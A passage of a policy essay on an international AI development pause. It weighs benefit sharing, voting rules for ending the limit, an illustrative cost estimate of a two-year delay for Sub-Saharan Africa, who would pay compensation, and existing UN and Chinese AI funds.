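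Sharing different things in different ways can reduce the conflict. For example, a government could receive older, safer models outright and use the newest only over the internet. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly makes stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside money and technology transfer. Pakistan would probably still ask who decides what counts as dangerous.

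There is also disagreement about the purpose of sharing benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) presents access to safe AI as an incentive that a group of countries could offer others in return for joining and obeying common rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this with "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, hold instead that everyone is already entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They cite the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons who developed forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Nobody knows how many mothers and babies died in the meantime. If withholding the forceps was wrong, offering them to other doctors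 in exchange for political support would also have been wrong.

If rich countries already owe poorer countries a share of AI's benefits, they cannot also offer that share in exchange for a poorer country's consent to a limit, and would have to add something to it. Climate donors never settled what baseline their funding had to exceed to count as additional, and AI donors would face the same dispute.

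Benefit sharing mainly answers the effect version of the charge. It does less to answer the motive version, because donors are often plainly self-interested. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States may share AI to win markets from China, and China has comparable reasons. However, a donor that expects to gain from its gifts may keep giving for longer than one that gives only out of kindness.

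### A vote on when the limit ends

Most countries have had very little say in international AI initiatives so far. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a 2024 United Nations count of which countries belonged to the seven most important ones. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and a hundred countries belonged to none.

The treaty designs would do little to change this. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council. They could admit other countries with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it could react quickly. For the sake of analysis, Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign first and then press others to join. That first group leaves out India, Brazil and all of Africa.

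The decision to end a limit deserves as much attention as the decision to start one. A two-year pause delays other countries, but one that lasts until the leading countries are satisfied could keep them behind for as long as it suits the leaders. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, germ warfare, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies what must be achieved for it to end. Instead, they mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

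Finke recommends a five-year limit on AI. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely go faster. If the members could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

The rule for what happens when members disagree matters more than the number of votes. Suppose that countries that build frontier AI and countries that don't each vote as a group, as donors and recipients do in the ozone fund, and that any decision needs a majority in both:

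- If the limit ends unless both groups renew it, either group can end it alone.
- If the limit continues until both groups lift it, either group can prolong it alone.

Governments that fear being held back should prefer the first rule because it gives them a way out, while those that mainly fear runaway AI should prefer the second. Finke's proposal is close to the first, so it addresses Dar's concern about gatekeeping better than it serves the countries most exposed to an accident. Neither rule could bind the United States or China for long if they can leave within four months.

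Poorer countries might also judge the conditions differently. Finke thinks it matters most that the conditions accurately reflect the danger, and less that everyone can verify them. But a government that suspects the leading countries' motives has good reason to put verification first. If American and Chinese experts announce that AI is still too dangerous for others to build, Nigeria needs some way to check that claim.

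A safety system can pass a checkable test and still fail later. Finke describes one that outside testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got past it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people got past it on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first test would have lifted the limit too early.

A share in decisions is the only one of these devices that directly addresses the motive version of the charge, because a suspicious government can look at the evidence and refuse. That government needs staff who understand the evidence, which is why the South Centre asks for help in building the ability to test and verify AI systems. A share in decisions is also worth little unless governments can bind their companies, because, as Chesterman points out, a small number of companies now decide what to build,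 how quickly, and when to release it.

Wider voting slows decisions, and with AI a delay could be dangerous. A sensible compromise might let a small council tighten the rules in an emergency for, say, ninety days, while the whole membership decides on anything longer.

### What a two-year delay might cost

Compensation needs a sum. The following calculation is only an illustration, and a different assumption in any line would change the result considerably. It takes the IMF's estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, and supposes that the gain rises evenly:

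- without a delay, the gain averages 2% for ten years, or 20% of one year's GDP in total
- with a two-year delay, it reaches only 3.2% by the tenth year and averages 1.6% for eight years, or 12.8% in total
- the delay therefore costs 7.2% of one year's GDP over the decade

The region's GDP is roughly $2 trillion, so this comes to $144 billion. But existing models would stay in use, so a slowdown would delay only the part of the gain that depends on models not yet built. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

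| Part of the gain that needs new models | Cost over ten years | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 25% | $36 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 50% | $72 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 100% | $144 billion | $14.4 billion |

Africa has received about a quarter of the climate finance that the OECD counts. In 2022 that would have been about $30 billion for the continent, including North Africa. Even the amount in the last row of the table is less than half of this. But most climate finance is loans, and compensation should be paid as grants. If Oxfam's much lower estimate of the money's real value applies equally to Africa, the continent received the equivalent of only $7 billion to $9 billion. Compensation of $3.6 billion a year would increase that by 40 to 50%, at a time when several donors are cutting their aid.

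The calculation leaves out growth in the region's economy, which would raise the cost, and any disaster that the slowdown prevents, which would lower the cost and might turn it into a gain. It also counts only income, so it includes the harm from a two-year delay in a malaria vaccine only as lost working days.

The choice of forecast matters more than any of these. Suppose instead that AI brought developing countries a century of progress in a decade. A country that waited two years, growing by 2% a year in the meantime, would then have about 30% less income in each later year of the boom than if it had not waited. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose $600 billion a year even at the present size of its economy, which is twenty times the continent's climate finance and more than any donor will pay.

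Monetary compensation is affordable if AI's effects are modest, but not if AI is as powerful as Amodei expects. Because the loss is so uncertain, a fixed sum is the wrong way to compensate for it. It would make more sense to combine modest grants now with a claim that grows if AI succeeds, such as shares in the companies that build it. If AI disappoints, the shares will be worth little, but the delay will also have caused little loss.

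### Who would pay, and who would believe them

The leading AI companies have a better reason to pay compensation than coal-burning countries had. Slowing down together would cost them little and save some of the money they spend racing each other. A charge on each large training run would fall on the few companies that create the danger and would benefit most from a common limit.

Companies rarely volunteer to share their profits. Dennis and colleagues point out that directors have duties to shareholders, which large gifts to foreigners might breach. OpenAI originally capped what its investors could earn, with everything above the cap to go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, when very large profits had become plausible. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not oblige them to share any profits.

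Governments could tax the companies and pass the money on. In practice this depends on the United States, and the prospects are poor. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) contrasts the American plan of 2025, which relies on deregulation to keep the country's lead, with China's talk of shared benefits. The United States rejects international controls on AI, so it is unlikely to pay others for accepting them, and its record on climate finance would make any promise to pay hard to believe. China might pay something voluntarily, but it has refused every obligation to contribute in the climate talks.

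Those offering compensation could hand over something of value at the start instead of promising it for later, which is economists' usual answer to a commitment problem. Companies could put shares in a trust before the limit takes effect. Donors could pay several years' grants into an account that recipients help to control. Developers could publish the weights of older models, which nobody can take back afterwards. That permanence is the main attraction for a country that expects to be let down, but it is a serious drawback if the model is dangerous.

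Payments that continue over time should be frequent and made in advance. If a leading country can leave on four months' notice, a recipient that waits a year for its money takes a risk that the donor does not.

A treaty could also let poorer countries suspend their help with enforcement if the money stops, while the ban on large training runs remained in force. Scher and colleagues' plan depends on finding large groups of chips wherever they are, so it needs customs officers and inspectors in many countries. The ozone treaty offers a precedent, since it protected countries that could not comply because their donors had not paid. A suspension would be too small to endanger the world, but a power worried about smuggled chips would notice it.

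### The funds and bodies that exist

The institution closest to a compensation fund is still a proposal. In 2025 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the General Assembly a report on *voluntary* ways to pay for AI capacity in developing countries, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Guterres has since named a target of $3 billion for a global fund. In July 2026 the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the fund, and in September Congo's prime minister spoke of it as a proposal.

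If a quarter of the gain needs new models, three billion dollars would cover less than a year of the illustrative cost for Sub-Saharan Africa. It would still be far more money than earlier efforts offered. Dennis and colleagues list an American-led partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024, and a programme of about the same size for Africa, funded by Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed new institutions for AI at a United Nations summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money". The Global Digital Justice Forum blames the shortage on a wider crisis in public development finance, and doubts that private investors will fill the gap, because the infrastructure poor countries need is risky and earns little.

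China's alternative has moved faster. In November 2025 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference still described the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation as a Chinese proposal. Less than a year later the organisation had founding members, including Pakistan. Member governments gain a place in an institution where the United States does not set the terms, though China may set them. No slowdown has been agreed, so membership is not compensation for one, and it gives Pakistan no vote over what companies in California do.

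The United Nations fund would not be compensation either, at least for now. But if governments paid into it soon, poorer countries would, as with the ozone fund, have some of the money before anyone asked them to accept a limit.
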